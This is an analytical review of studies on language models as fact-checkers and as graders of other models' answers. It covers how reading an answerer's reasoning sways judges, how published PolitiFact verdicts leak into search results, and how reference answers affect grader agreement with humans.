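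### When the judge can read the answerer's reasoning

A developer can also show the judge the text that a reasoning model wrote before its answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether this helps. A model answered 500 questions from each of several sets, using only its own knowledge. Ten judges then saw either the question and the short answer, or the question, the answer and the full reasoning. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure that the answer was correct, which counts as a pass, and "uncertain" otherwise. The judges gave their verdicts without any reasoning of their own.

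The table covers Natural Questions, where the answerer, Qwen3-8B, got 23.2% of the questions right. Each cell gives the result without the reasoning and then with it. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's published shares.

| Judge | Answers passed | Agreement with the truth | False-pass rate | Right answers not passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 67 → 55 |
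| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 32.2% → 63.6% | 79.4% → 52.8% | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 78 → 64 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 79 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 73 → 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 81 → 74 |

Reading the answerer's reasoning made the two weaker judges in the table accept far more wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B, 34.0% of all answers were wrong answers that it doubted at first but accepted after reading the reasoning. In one case, the question was about the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The reasoning placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a consistent story about the wrong woman.

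Claude and DeepSeek used the reasoning to catch errors. Reasoning can contain signs of its own weaknesses. For example, Qwen3-8B answered 1958 for Toyota's arrival in the United States after noting that some sources might say 1957, the reference answer. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use reasoning selectively. Claude's agreement rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, which seems to support this.

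Claude's balanced accuracy fell from 81 to 74 when it saw the answerer's reasoning, because it failed to pass 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Its agreement with the truth still rose, because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, which favours a stricter judge. A judge that always replied "uncertain" would have agreed with the truth 76.8% of the time, slightly more than Claude did without the reasoning. The prompt may have encouraged this strictness, since a judge that thinks an answer is probably right could reasonably reply "uncertain". Only DeepSeek improved on both agreement and balanced accuracy.

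Two details in the paper's main table could mislead a reader. The paper defines "overconfidence" as the proportion of incorrect answers that a judge accepts, but agreement and the two error columns add up to 100 in each row, so the figures are shares of all answers. Claude's 5.8% overconfidence with reasoning corresponds to a false-pass rate of 7.6%. For HotpotQA, Claude's pass rates and overconfidence figures are identical to Llama3-8B's, which is evidently a copying error, so they are not safe to cite. Claude's agreement figures for HotpotQA do differ from Llama3-8B's, and they fell from 84.6% to 78.4% when Claude saw the reasoning.

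The size of the effect on weak judges is also uncertain. In a second experiment on Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered 36.6% of the questions correctly. Seeing the reasoning raised its pass rate as a judge only from 53.7% to 61.7%, and its agreement stayed at about 63%. When Qwen3-8B answered and judged in a single reply, it passed 61.4% of its answers, almost the same share as when it judged the same kind of text in a separate prompt, so knowing that it had written the answer made no visible difference.

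### Why passing everything can look like good judging

On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it could read the same reasoning. But Qwen3-8B had answered 94.0% of these word problems correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would score almost as well.

When Qwen3-8B saw the reasoning, it passed 99.0% of the answers. It passed 26 of the 30 wrong answers, compared with 12 when it saw only the answers. It also stopped rejecting right answers. Because right answers were far more numerous, its agreement rate rose even though its balanced accuracy fell from 68 to 57.

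Tu and colleagues checked this with 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder mathematics problems. Seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 70.7% to 92.1% and lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%. On GSM8K, seeing the reasoning had also led the judge to pass more answers, but its agreement had risen.

### Persuasive reasoning and damaged reasoning

Strong judges handled Qwen3-8B's reasoning, but Qwen3-8B is a small model whose reasoning contains many visible mistakes. The table shows how seeing the reasoning of four answerers changed three strong judges' agreement with the truth on Natural Questions, in percentage points.

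| Judge | Qwen3-8B answers | Qwen3-14B answers | Qwen3-32B answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | −3.4 | −2.6 | −36.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +12.8 | −1.0 | +3.4 | −31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +8.2 | 0.0 | −2.6 | −34.2 |

All of the judges were less accurate when they saw DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning. Claude's verdicts matched the truth 90.0% of the time when it saw only the answers, but 55.8% of the time when it also saw the reasoning. GPT-4o fell from 88.0% to 51.6%, and its false-pass rate rose from 17% to 87%. This time the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the change, because it was almost even, with 46.4% of the answers correct.

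The judges could tell right answers from wrong ones quite well without DeepSeek's reasoning, but less well when they read it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong, though the experiment doesn't isolate those qualities. The result is worrying for anyone who uses one strong model to check another.

To find out what judges respond to, the researchers damaged Qwen3-8B's reasoning in controlled ways. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, and called this a disruption of fluency. They then made the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. They left the answers unchanged, and 44.8% of them were correct. The table shows how many answers each judge passed when the statements came at the start of the reasoning.

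| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true statements added | One of the four made false | Version labelled "all wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The irrelevant statements do not affect whether an answer is correct, yet they made most judges much stricter. GPT-4o passed only 18.4% of the answers after the true statements were added, so it must not have passed at least 59% of the correct ones. DeepSeek passed almost none. Because the inserted sentences are fluent, the test is about whether the reasoning is coherent. A judge may take a sudden remark about the Pacific Ocean as a sign that the answerer has malfunctioned.

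False statements generally made judges even stricter, but adding more of them didn't always increase the effect. This may be partly due to a misprint or mix-up, because the "all wrong" text printed in the paper contains one fewer false statement than the version before it. The position of the statements had a clearer effect. When the four true statements came at the end, Qwen3-8B passed 86.0% of the answers and GPT-4o passed 39.2%, much closer to the results with the original reasoning.

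These tests show that a text's general credibility affects judges' verdicts, and that coherence has a large effect. They don't show whether a judge can find the false step on which a particular answer depends, because none of the inserted statements was relevant to the question. The judges also had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, and reasoning might have helped them disregard the irrelevant statements.

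### What separating the checker from the draft achieves

A checker that can't see the draft answer or the reasoning behind it can't copy the draft's mistakes or be persuaded by the argument for them. Hiding the draft improved Chain-of-Verification on all three tasks. Verdicts were good when DeepSeek's reasoning was hidden but nearly worthless when it was visible. Small judges in JSFactCheckBench also accepted almost everything when they saw the answer a claim came from, so the effect isn't limited to reasoning.

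But separate questions can't correct an error that the model repeats however it is asked. They probably helped so much with long lists and biographies because a model often makes errors there that it would not make if asked directly. A short answer produced after reasoning contains fewer errors of that kind. Its remaining errors come mostly from missing or false knowledge, and the checker needs a source to correct them.

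Hiding the reasoning can also discard useful evidence, since DeepSeek judged Qwen3-8B's answers better when it saw the reasoning. But this benefit appeared mainly with the weakest answerer and only for some judges, and the harm from seeing a persuasive answerer's reasoning was several times larger. Withholding the reasoning is therefore the safer default unless a developer has tested the particular pair of models.

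The most promising design would turn each claim in a draft into an open question, have a model answer it from search results without seeing the draft, and then compare that answer with the claim. The experiments support each part of this design, but neither measured the effect of combining search with hiding the draft, because Dhuliawala and colleagues used no search and Gou and colleagues left the draft in the prompt.

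## Tests of commercial chatbots on claims checked by journalists

When someone asks a chatbot whether a politician's statement is true, the answer depends on the model, reasoning and search that the company has combined in its product. The user doesn't design the prompt or select the evidence. Researchers can test such products against thousands of expert verdicts, at little cost, by using claims that journalists have already checked. But a chatbot with search can find those verdicts on the web.

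### Fifteen models on 6,137 PolitiFact claims

The American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rates statements as true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or "pants on fire", which means both false and ridiculous. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims. Each model received a claim and the name of its source, and answered with one of the six labels or "not enough information".

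Some of the models were reasoning models and some could search the web. Every model was tested a second time with summaries of PolitiFact's own articles in the prompt. A program picked these summaries from a database of 24,451. The table gives macro-F1 over the six labels, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
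| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with search | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
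| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Without help, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. GPT-4o chose PolitiFact's label for 27% of the claims, while answering "false" every time would have matched 31% (though with a macro-F1 of only 0.08). The score measures agreement with one organisation's ratings, so GPT-4o may still be able to tell true from false. A model gets no credit for answering "mostly true" where PolitiFact chose "half true", and the line between "false" and "pants on fire" depends on how ridiculous someone finds the claim.

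DeVerna and colleagues compared four reasoning models with standard models. Three of the reasoning models scored higher, by an average of 0.06, and Gemini's scored 0.03 lower. The researchers call the benefit minimal, but that understates the gain for o1, which matched PolitiFact on 42% of the claims, 15 percentage points more than GPT-4o.

Search raised macro-F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and by about 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but both Gemini models did slightly worse with it. Only 14 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 6,137 answers with search contained a link, so its searches may rarely have found anything useful.

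PolitiFact's summaries had the largest effect, raising macro-F1 by 233% on average. This percentage is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on the starting score. The smallest Llama model improved by 173% but reached only 0.38, while GPT-4o with search improved by 21% and reached 0.92. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

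### Finding a verdict or judging the evidence

Each summary ended with "PolitiFact verdict:" and the rating. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries from input that included the rating, so the rest of each summary explained why PolitiFact had reached that verdict. For 98% of the claims, the six summaries in the prompt included the one of the article about that claim. A person could therefore have matched PolitiFact about 98% of the time by finding that summary and copying its rating, without weighing any evidence.

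The right summary was missing for only about 3% of claims, but GPT-4o matched 86% of the ratings and o1 87%. Part of the shortfall came from abstentions, since the models withheld a label for roughly one claim in ten on average. The smallest Llama model matched just 41% even though its prompt usually contained the answer, so access to the information clearly wasn't enough for that model. The experiment can't support the conclusion about reasoning for the larger models, because the task required hardly any reasoning.

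Web search also let the models find PolitiFact's published verdicts. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim it was judging in 46% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini in 44%. Among answers with any link, the share was about 70%. The models may also have read the article without linking to it, and their most-cited sources included two other fact-checking sites, FactCheck.org and Snopes. DeVerna and colleagues don't compare accuracy between answers that linked to PolitiFact's article and answers that didn't, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on it.

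A chatbot that finds a journalist's verdict serves its user well, because the journalist may have spent days on the claim and interviewed people the chatbot can't reach. But its score is then weak evidence of how it will handle claims that nobody has checked, which are common. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts on the social network X that users had asked its chatbot, Grok, about. Only 7,745 of them, or 11%, overlapped with Community Notes, the system through which X's users attach corrections to posts. Even when a correction exists, it may be another model's verdict. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites a report that eight AI bots now write half of all Community Notes.

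### Earlier tests that kept PolitiFact out of the search results

Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, had already tried to prevent this leak. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 with each label. In one condition, the models judged from memory. In the other, they wrote up to three Google queries per claim and read previews of ten results per query, after a program had removed everything published by PolitiFact.

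The two studies used the same six labels, so their results are roughly comparable. The table gives accuracy averaged over the labels, which for the 2023 study was calculated from its published figures.

| Model | PolitiFact's pages | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Removed | 25% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | Removed | 37% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | Available | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | Available | 27% | 59% |

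Search made almost no difference to how often the models chose the exact label when PolitiFact was removed, but it added 49 points for GPT-4o when PolitiFact was available. The later models also had better search tools, and the studies seem to treat abstentions differently. Quelle and Bovet report accuracies such as 92.19%, which is impossible with 500 claims, so they apparently left out claims that a model called "uncertain". DeVerna and colleagues appear to count an abstention as a miss. Still, one would expect a gap this large if GPT-4o's gain came mostly from looking up PolitiFact's ratings.

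Search did help the older models with the simpler question of whether a claim was broadly true or false. When the researchers merged the six labels into two, average accuracy rose from 64% to 73% for GPT-3.5 and from 75% to 78% for GPT-4. Accuracy improved only on broadly true claims. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 10 points on those claims and fell by 4 points on broadly false ones.

The 2023 test also had leaks. For Donald Trump's claim that the Obama administration had paid Iran a $400 million ransom, the search results included CNN's fact-check of his tweets on the subject. The researchers also didn't limit the results by date, which could mislead a model. In September 2014, Paul Ryan said that Miller Brewing was no longer a US company, and PolitiFact rated the claim true because the parent company was overseas. The search returned pages from 2023, after the American company Molson Coors had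 gained full ownership, and the model answered "false".

*Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (Fontana, Corso and colleagues, 2025) tested open models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families on about 1,000 claims from several fact-checking organisations. A model could search Google or Wikipedia once, with Google restricted to pages dated up to a week before the claim. The paper is inconsistent about the result. In the results section, both sources improved accuracy, especially when the model read summaries of the pages, but the conclusion is that outside knowledge didn't help. The abstract reports no significant improvement, which suggests a small gain.

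Another result from this study casts more doubt on the whole method. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model that the researchers had trained on the labelled claims, beat every large model on the search task, although it saw only the claims and so couldn't check them against a source. Its success suggests that true and false claims in fact-checkers' archives differ in wording or subject, and a chatbot could exploit the same differences.

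Fontana and colleagues also compared 24 prompts, some of which included the chain-of-thought instruction "Let's think step-by-step". No type of prompt was best for every model. This result is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because all 24 prompts asked for an explanation before the score. The researchers also used these prompts only in tasks that gave the model a fact-checking article, and in one of those tasks the model had to report the article's verdict.

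### How to build a test without the leak

Niwa and colleagues excluded fact-checking sites from their Japanese test set, but other pages written after a claim can also reveal whether it was true. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured this effect with 2,513 AVeriTeC claims. They removed evidence from fact-checking sites and dated the remaining pages. They then gave the open model Qwen3-14B, with reasoning turned off, either all of these pages or only those they could date to before the claim.

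| Claims | Earlier evidence only | All evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,361 claims with no earlier evidence found | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| 1,152 claims with some earlier evidence | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| All 2,513 claims | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Later evidence added about 6 points overall, much of it from having some evidence instead of none. Where earlier evidence existed, the gain was 3.1 points. Lu and Setiawan treat this as the most hindsight could have added, because their method also discarded pages it couldn't date. So on this dataset, hindsight inflates scores much less than published ratings seem to have inflated GPT-4o's.

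The effect of a model's memory is harder to remove. When Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in claims with placeholders, Qwen's accuracy without evidence fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims it accepted fell from 42% to 13%. They conclude that the model had been recalling outcomes. However, some drop was inevitable, because nobody could verify that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine. Lu and Setiawan tried to account for this with GPT-2-XL, which was trained before most of the events and accepted more true claims after the change. GPT-2-XL is a poor comparison, because on the original claims it was less accurate than always answering "false" would have been.

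Testing models on new claims doesn't fully prevent them from relying on their training data. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims that fact-checkers published in late 2025, after the tested models' training data ended, and found that the models could often verify them from older information, since a new article may concern an event from years ago. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) avoids this problem by using 225 facts, such as drug-label details and sports records, whose values changed after 16 February 2026. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions about these facts correctly, which shows how much a model could infer or guess.

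Search engines' date filters let through too much later information for tests on old claims. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that about a third of the pages returned under Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters contained information from after the cutoff, because site owners update pages and add new material around them. Fontana and colleagues' filter probably had the same weakness. Instructions to the chatbot are an even weaker safeguard. For *Fact-check?* (2026), researchers had Perplexity, a chatbot built around search, judge social media posts and told it not to speculate about what any fact-checker had said, but that instruction doesn't keep fact-checkers' pages out of the search results.

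In the cleanest test, journalists would check new claims and withhold their verdicts until the chatbots had answered. The test should include plenty of ordinary true claims, since about 90% of the claims in Fontana and colleagues' source collection were false. *LiveFact* (2026) creates true claims by having a model write them from news reports, though a classifier might then learn to recognise the model's style. For old claims, researchers could use stored copies of pages from before each claim and remove every page that reports a verdict. Some claims could not be settled from those pages, for example because the decisive document appeared a week later, and "not enough information" would then have to be scored as the correct verdict.

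DeVerna and colleagues conclude that access to information is the main limit on the models' performance. Giving the same models the sources that PolitiFact's journalists relied on, without the articles or ratings, would test this. If scores stayed near 0.9, the conclusion would hold. If they fell to 0.5, most of the gain would have come from copying PolitiFact's ratings.

### Which part of the product made the difference

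Tests of products can show how often their users will get a wrong answer, but not why one product does better than another. OpenAI sold search as a separate model, and the version that DeVerna and colleagues tested dates from March 2025, four months after their version of GPT-4o. The 0.50 gain therefore includes the effects of any other changes between the two models. The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o likewise includes the effects of every difference in their training. Google's search could be turned on or off in the same model, which in principle allows a cleaner comparison, but the researchers also had to add formatting instructions when it was on.

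They also sent their prompts through the companies' programming interfaces, with randomness set to zero. A person using the app may get a different system prompt, a different default model or a search that starts automatically. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) addresses this difference for pseudo-science by testing several models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through both the programming interface and the website.

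Researchers have to hold some parts fixed to study the others separately. In one part of *Retrieved but Not Read*, every model gets the same ten search results for each fact and the same tools for opening and searching pages, so differences between models can't come from the search engine's ranking. The researchers also record how often a model answers from the previews without opening any page. Fixing the search results makes the test less realistic, because a company's own search may return quite different ones.

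### Chatbots as fact-checkers in 2026

The models DeVerna and colleagues tested are all old now, and newer ones probably score higher without search. Claude Opus 4.8's 81% on AVeriTeC claims without evidence suggests this, but it is hard to compare with GPT-4o's 27% because the labels differ and models may have memorized the published cases. No 2026 test described here repeats the PolitiFact comparison with current models.

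Chatbot search has also improved, at least in Google's products. *Althea* (2026) ran ten claims through tools available in late 2025. ChatGPT with GPT-5 gave the right verdict on all ten, Google's AI Mode missed one and Perplexity missed two. AI Mode uses a Gemini model, so Gemini's search failure in the earlier study was probably specific to that version. But Google's ordinary search results also led to the right verdict on eight of the ten claims, and for one claim they displayed a Snopes rating of "False". Ten claims whose verdicts are this easy to find are not enough to rank the best chatbots or to show that they beat a search engine.

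Larger differences appeared in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote 30 questions based on false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv in June 2026 and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Six chatbots challenged such falsehoods more often than four search engines did (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, according to NPR's own account (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The chatbots and the summaries are both AI products with search, so the way a company sets up the product matters.

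The monastery question was about an event only weeks old, so the result is more relevant to breaking news than anything in the PolitiFact study, which DeVerna and colleagues say didn't test breaking news. But every question in the chatbot test contained or implied a falsehood, so the test can't show how often the chatbots would reject a true report of an attack.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published a less favourable result the same week. It asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and more than one repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the subject. A published verdict therefore doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the chatbot still has to find and use that verdict. The results of the two tests are compatible, because many news outlets cover state propaganda about a war, whereas a fake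 image may have only one article that debunks it.

Some evidence also suggests that search models can judge claims that no journalist has rated. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the search version of GPT-4o to score the accuracy of statements that a chatbot had made while trying to persuade people. In an earlier validation of this procedure, the model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Few of the statements can have had published verdicts, so the model probably did more than look them up. However, the correlation shows only that the model ranked the messages much as the professionals did. It would be the same if the model had scored every message 20 points too high.

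Most of the evidence for languages other than English is older. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in many languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. The 73% must therefore refer only to the claims it decided, so it was right on about 42% of all the claims. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 was right on about 58%, because it abstained much less.

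Quelle and Bovet tested GPT-3.5 in 14 languages, with the fact-checkers' sites removed from its search results. Without search, it judged 27% of Telugu claims correctly in the original and 60% in English translation. With search, it reached about 84% in both. In Tamil, even with search, it judged only 55% of the originals correctly, compared with 81% of the translations. Accuracy can be compared fairly between originals and their translations, but not between languages, because the mix of true and false claims differed. A developer whose chatbot does badly in one language could try translating claims into English before the model judges them.

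## Studies of models used as graders of other models' answers

A company comparing ten chatbots on a thousand questions has ten thousand answers to mark. It usually has another language model, the grader, mark them. Each chatbot's score is the share of its answers that the grader passes, so the grader's mistakes affect the published scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis in which fewer than 8% of the text-generation studies that used a model as a grader had explicitly compared it with human judgments.

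### Three ways to set up a grader

One problem in MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, is to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3. Suppose a chatbot answers 0.

Suppose a chatbot is asked for the area of a triangle and answers 0, when the correct answer is 3. A grader with the reference answer only has to detect that 0 and 3 differ, while a grader without it has to calculate the area. Choosing between two chatbots' answers, such as 0 and 3, still requires some knowledge of triangles, but a weak reason to prefer one is enough, and a random choice is right half the time.

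Reasoning and retrieval matter least when the grader has a good reference answer. Retrieval would only fetch a fact that the prompt already contains, and the grader can compare the two answers without reasoning about the subject. It still has to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, found that 92% of a grader's mistakes were rejections of answers that human raters had accepted. Some graders wrongly reject answers that fit the facts but leave out detail.

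Models that grade one answer at a time without a reference answer tend to give high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 such graders and found that their ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. Comparing two answers forces the grader to choose, but the order of the answers can then affect its choice. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) gave inconsistent judgments on 76% of the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so on 25%. Careful researchers therefore have the model grade each pair in both orders.

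### Graders that can't answer the question themselves

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can grade answers to questions that they get wrong themselves. They took 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench and added 160 new ones on business and finance, written with experts. Six models from 2024 answered every question, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the same models acted as graders. Every grader could reason before its verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts, so any benefit from a reference answer was in addition to any from reasoning and voting.

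They measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the grader and the analysts agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. The table gives kappa for answers graded one at a time, with separate values for questions the grader had itself answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly.

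| Grader | Right: no reference | Right: own answer as reference | Right: human reference | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own answer as reference | Wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 (34 billion) | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
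| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

On questions they had got wrong themselves, no grader had a kappa above 0.26 without a reference, but all had at least 0.55 with a human reference. Kappa is sensitive to the mix of right and wrong answers, which differs between the questions graders had got right and those they had got wrong. But with a human reference, most graders did about as well on both groups, so the mix can't explain most of the gap between the groups without one. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) similarly concluded that models could accurately grade answers to questions they had failed when they had the reference.

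Using the grader's own answer as the reference is risky. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, this raised its kappa from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.14 on questions it couldn't. Its kappa over all the questions rose from 0.47 to 0.64, so the overall figure hides the drop on questions it couldn't answer.

The small Qwen model with human-written references agrees with people better than GPT-4o with model-written references when grading answers one at a time (0.63 against 0.52), but worse when judging pairs (0.56 against 0.64). The paper's abstract says Qwen agrees better without limiting the claim to single answers. A good reference can make up for much of a grader's lack of ability, but not always all of it.

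A grader does worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. MT-Bench's reference for the triangle question gave the area as 0, so a grader that followed it would have marked every correct answer wrong. GPT-4 wrote these references, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues checked were wrong or inconsistent. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. It was 0.69 with references written by people and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had confirmed them, a difference that could be due to chance. So a person can probably check a model's answer and use it as the reference instead of writing a new one.

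The analysts could see the human references when they marked the answers. Any mistakes in the references could therefore affect both the analysts and the graders given the same references, which may have raised those graders' kappas a little.

### Questions with many acceptable answers

A reference answer can mislead graders when several answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had graders look for errors in news summaries. A correct reference summary alone did not help, as balanced accuracy was 0.552 with it and 0.565 without it. When the graders had the news article, adding the reference summary erased 82% of the gain in precision from the article. The graders probably mistook differences between two acceptable summaries for errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

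A model that grades summaries therefore needs the source document. On LLM-AggreFact, the set of document-claim pairs that Rao and colleagues also used, providing the source raised the balanced accuracy of three graders from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the information given to a grader matters more than the choice of grader. The test exaggerates the source's importance, because its labels record whether the document supports the claim, which a grader can only guess without the document. Still, when the source was missing, paying more for a grader improved accuracy very little.

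Another option for open-ended work is a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, a rubric raised the correlation between a grader's scores and an expert's from 0.204 to 0.627. Someone without financial expertise wrote the grader's prompt, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

### Splitting an answer into facts and searching for each

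Nobody can write a reference for every fact that might appear in a long answer. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which finds evidence as it grades:

1. A model splits the answer into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the Leaning Tower of Pisa".
3. It sets aside facts that aren't relevant to the question.
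4. It searches the web for each remaining fact and decides whether the results support it.

The original version used GPT-3.5 and Google results, according to *HalluLens* (2025). If $S$ facts have support and $N$ don't, the answer's score is

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of supported facts that a reader is assumed to want. With $K = 100$, an answer with 80 supported and 20 unsupported facts scores 0.80, while an answer with 20 facts, all supported, scores 0.33. The score therefore rewards length as well as accuracy.

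SAFE's developers reported that it sometimes did better than human annotators. Those annotators weren't experts, as Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) note in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, so the result is much weaker than it sounds. Non-experts in a hurry may judge an answer by how assertive it is, and professional fact-checkers would be much harder to outperform. SAFE also relies on the model's own reading of the search results and doesn't separately check the quality of the pages. Its "not supported" label covers both claims that the pages contradict and claims they don't mention.

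*FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE to save money. The two versions' counts of supported facts per answer correlated at 0.93, and their counts of unsupported facts at 0.82. The 0.93 overstates their agreement, since a long answer will have more supported facts under almost any method. Agreement was weaker on unsupported facts, which are the ones a fact-checker needs to find.

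Findeis and colleagues adapted SAFE to choose the better of two answers. A model first decides whether fact-checking would be useful. If so, the system splits both answers into facts, searches for each one, and gives all the results to a model that reasons and then picks an answer. Otherwise, an ordinary grader chooses. The researchers dropped SAFE's relevance step because a false statement might count against an answer even if it is irrelevant to the question.

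To test it, they had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 questions, then planted one to three errors in one answer of each pair. In one pair, one answer gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa nine storeys and the other eight. The table shows how often GPT-4o, with and without fact-checking, preferred the answer without planted errors.

| Prompt for the ordinary grader | Without fact-checking | With fact-checking |
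|---|---|---|
| Simple request to pick the better text | 63% | 81% |
| ArenaHard prompt, which has the grader write its own answer first | 78% | 80% |

The two figures with fact-checking describe almost the same system, because it returned only about 2% of these pairs to the ordinary grader and the researchers reused the same fact-checking runs in both rows. The big difference is between the two prompts without search. The longer prompt alone produced 15 of the 18 points gained, with a small fraction of the effort. Fact-checking gained two more pairs in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

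Writing an answer first may not have produced the 15 points, because the ArenaHard prompt also contains fuller instructions and the researchers extracted its verdicts differently. But the explanation is plausible, because GPT-4o has probably learned how many storeys the tower has, and writing its own answer puts that number in the text, where the model can compare it with the two candidate answers. Its own answer wouldn't help with questions about recent events or obscure people, and search should add much more there, but the experiment didn't include such questions.

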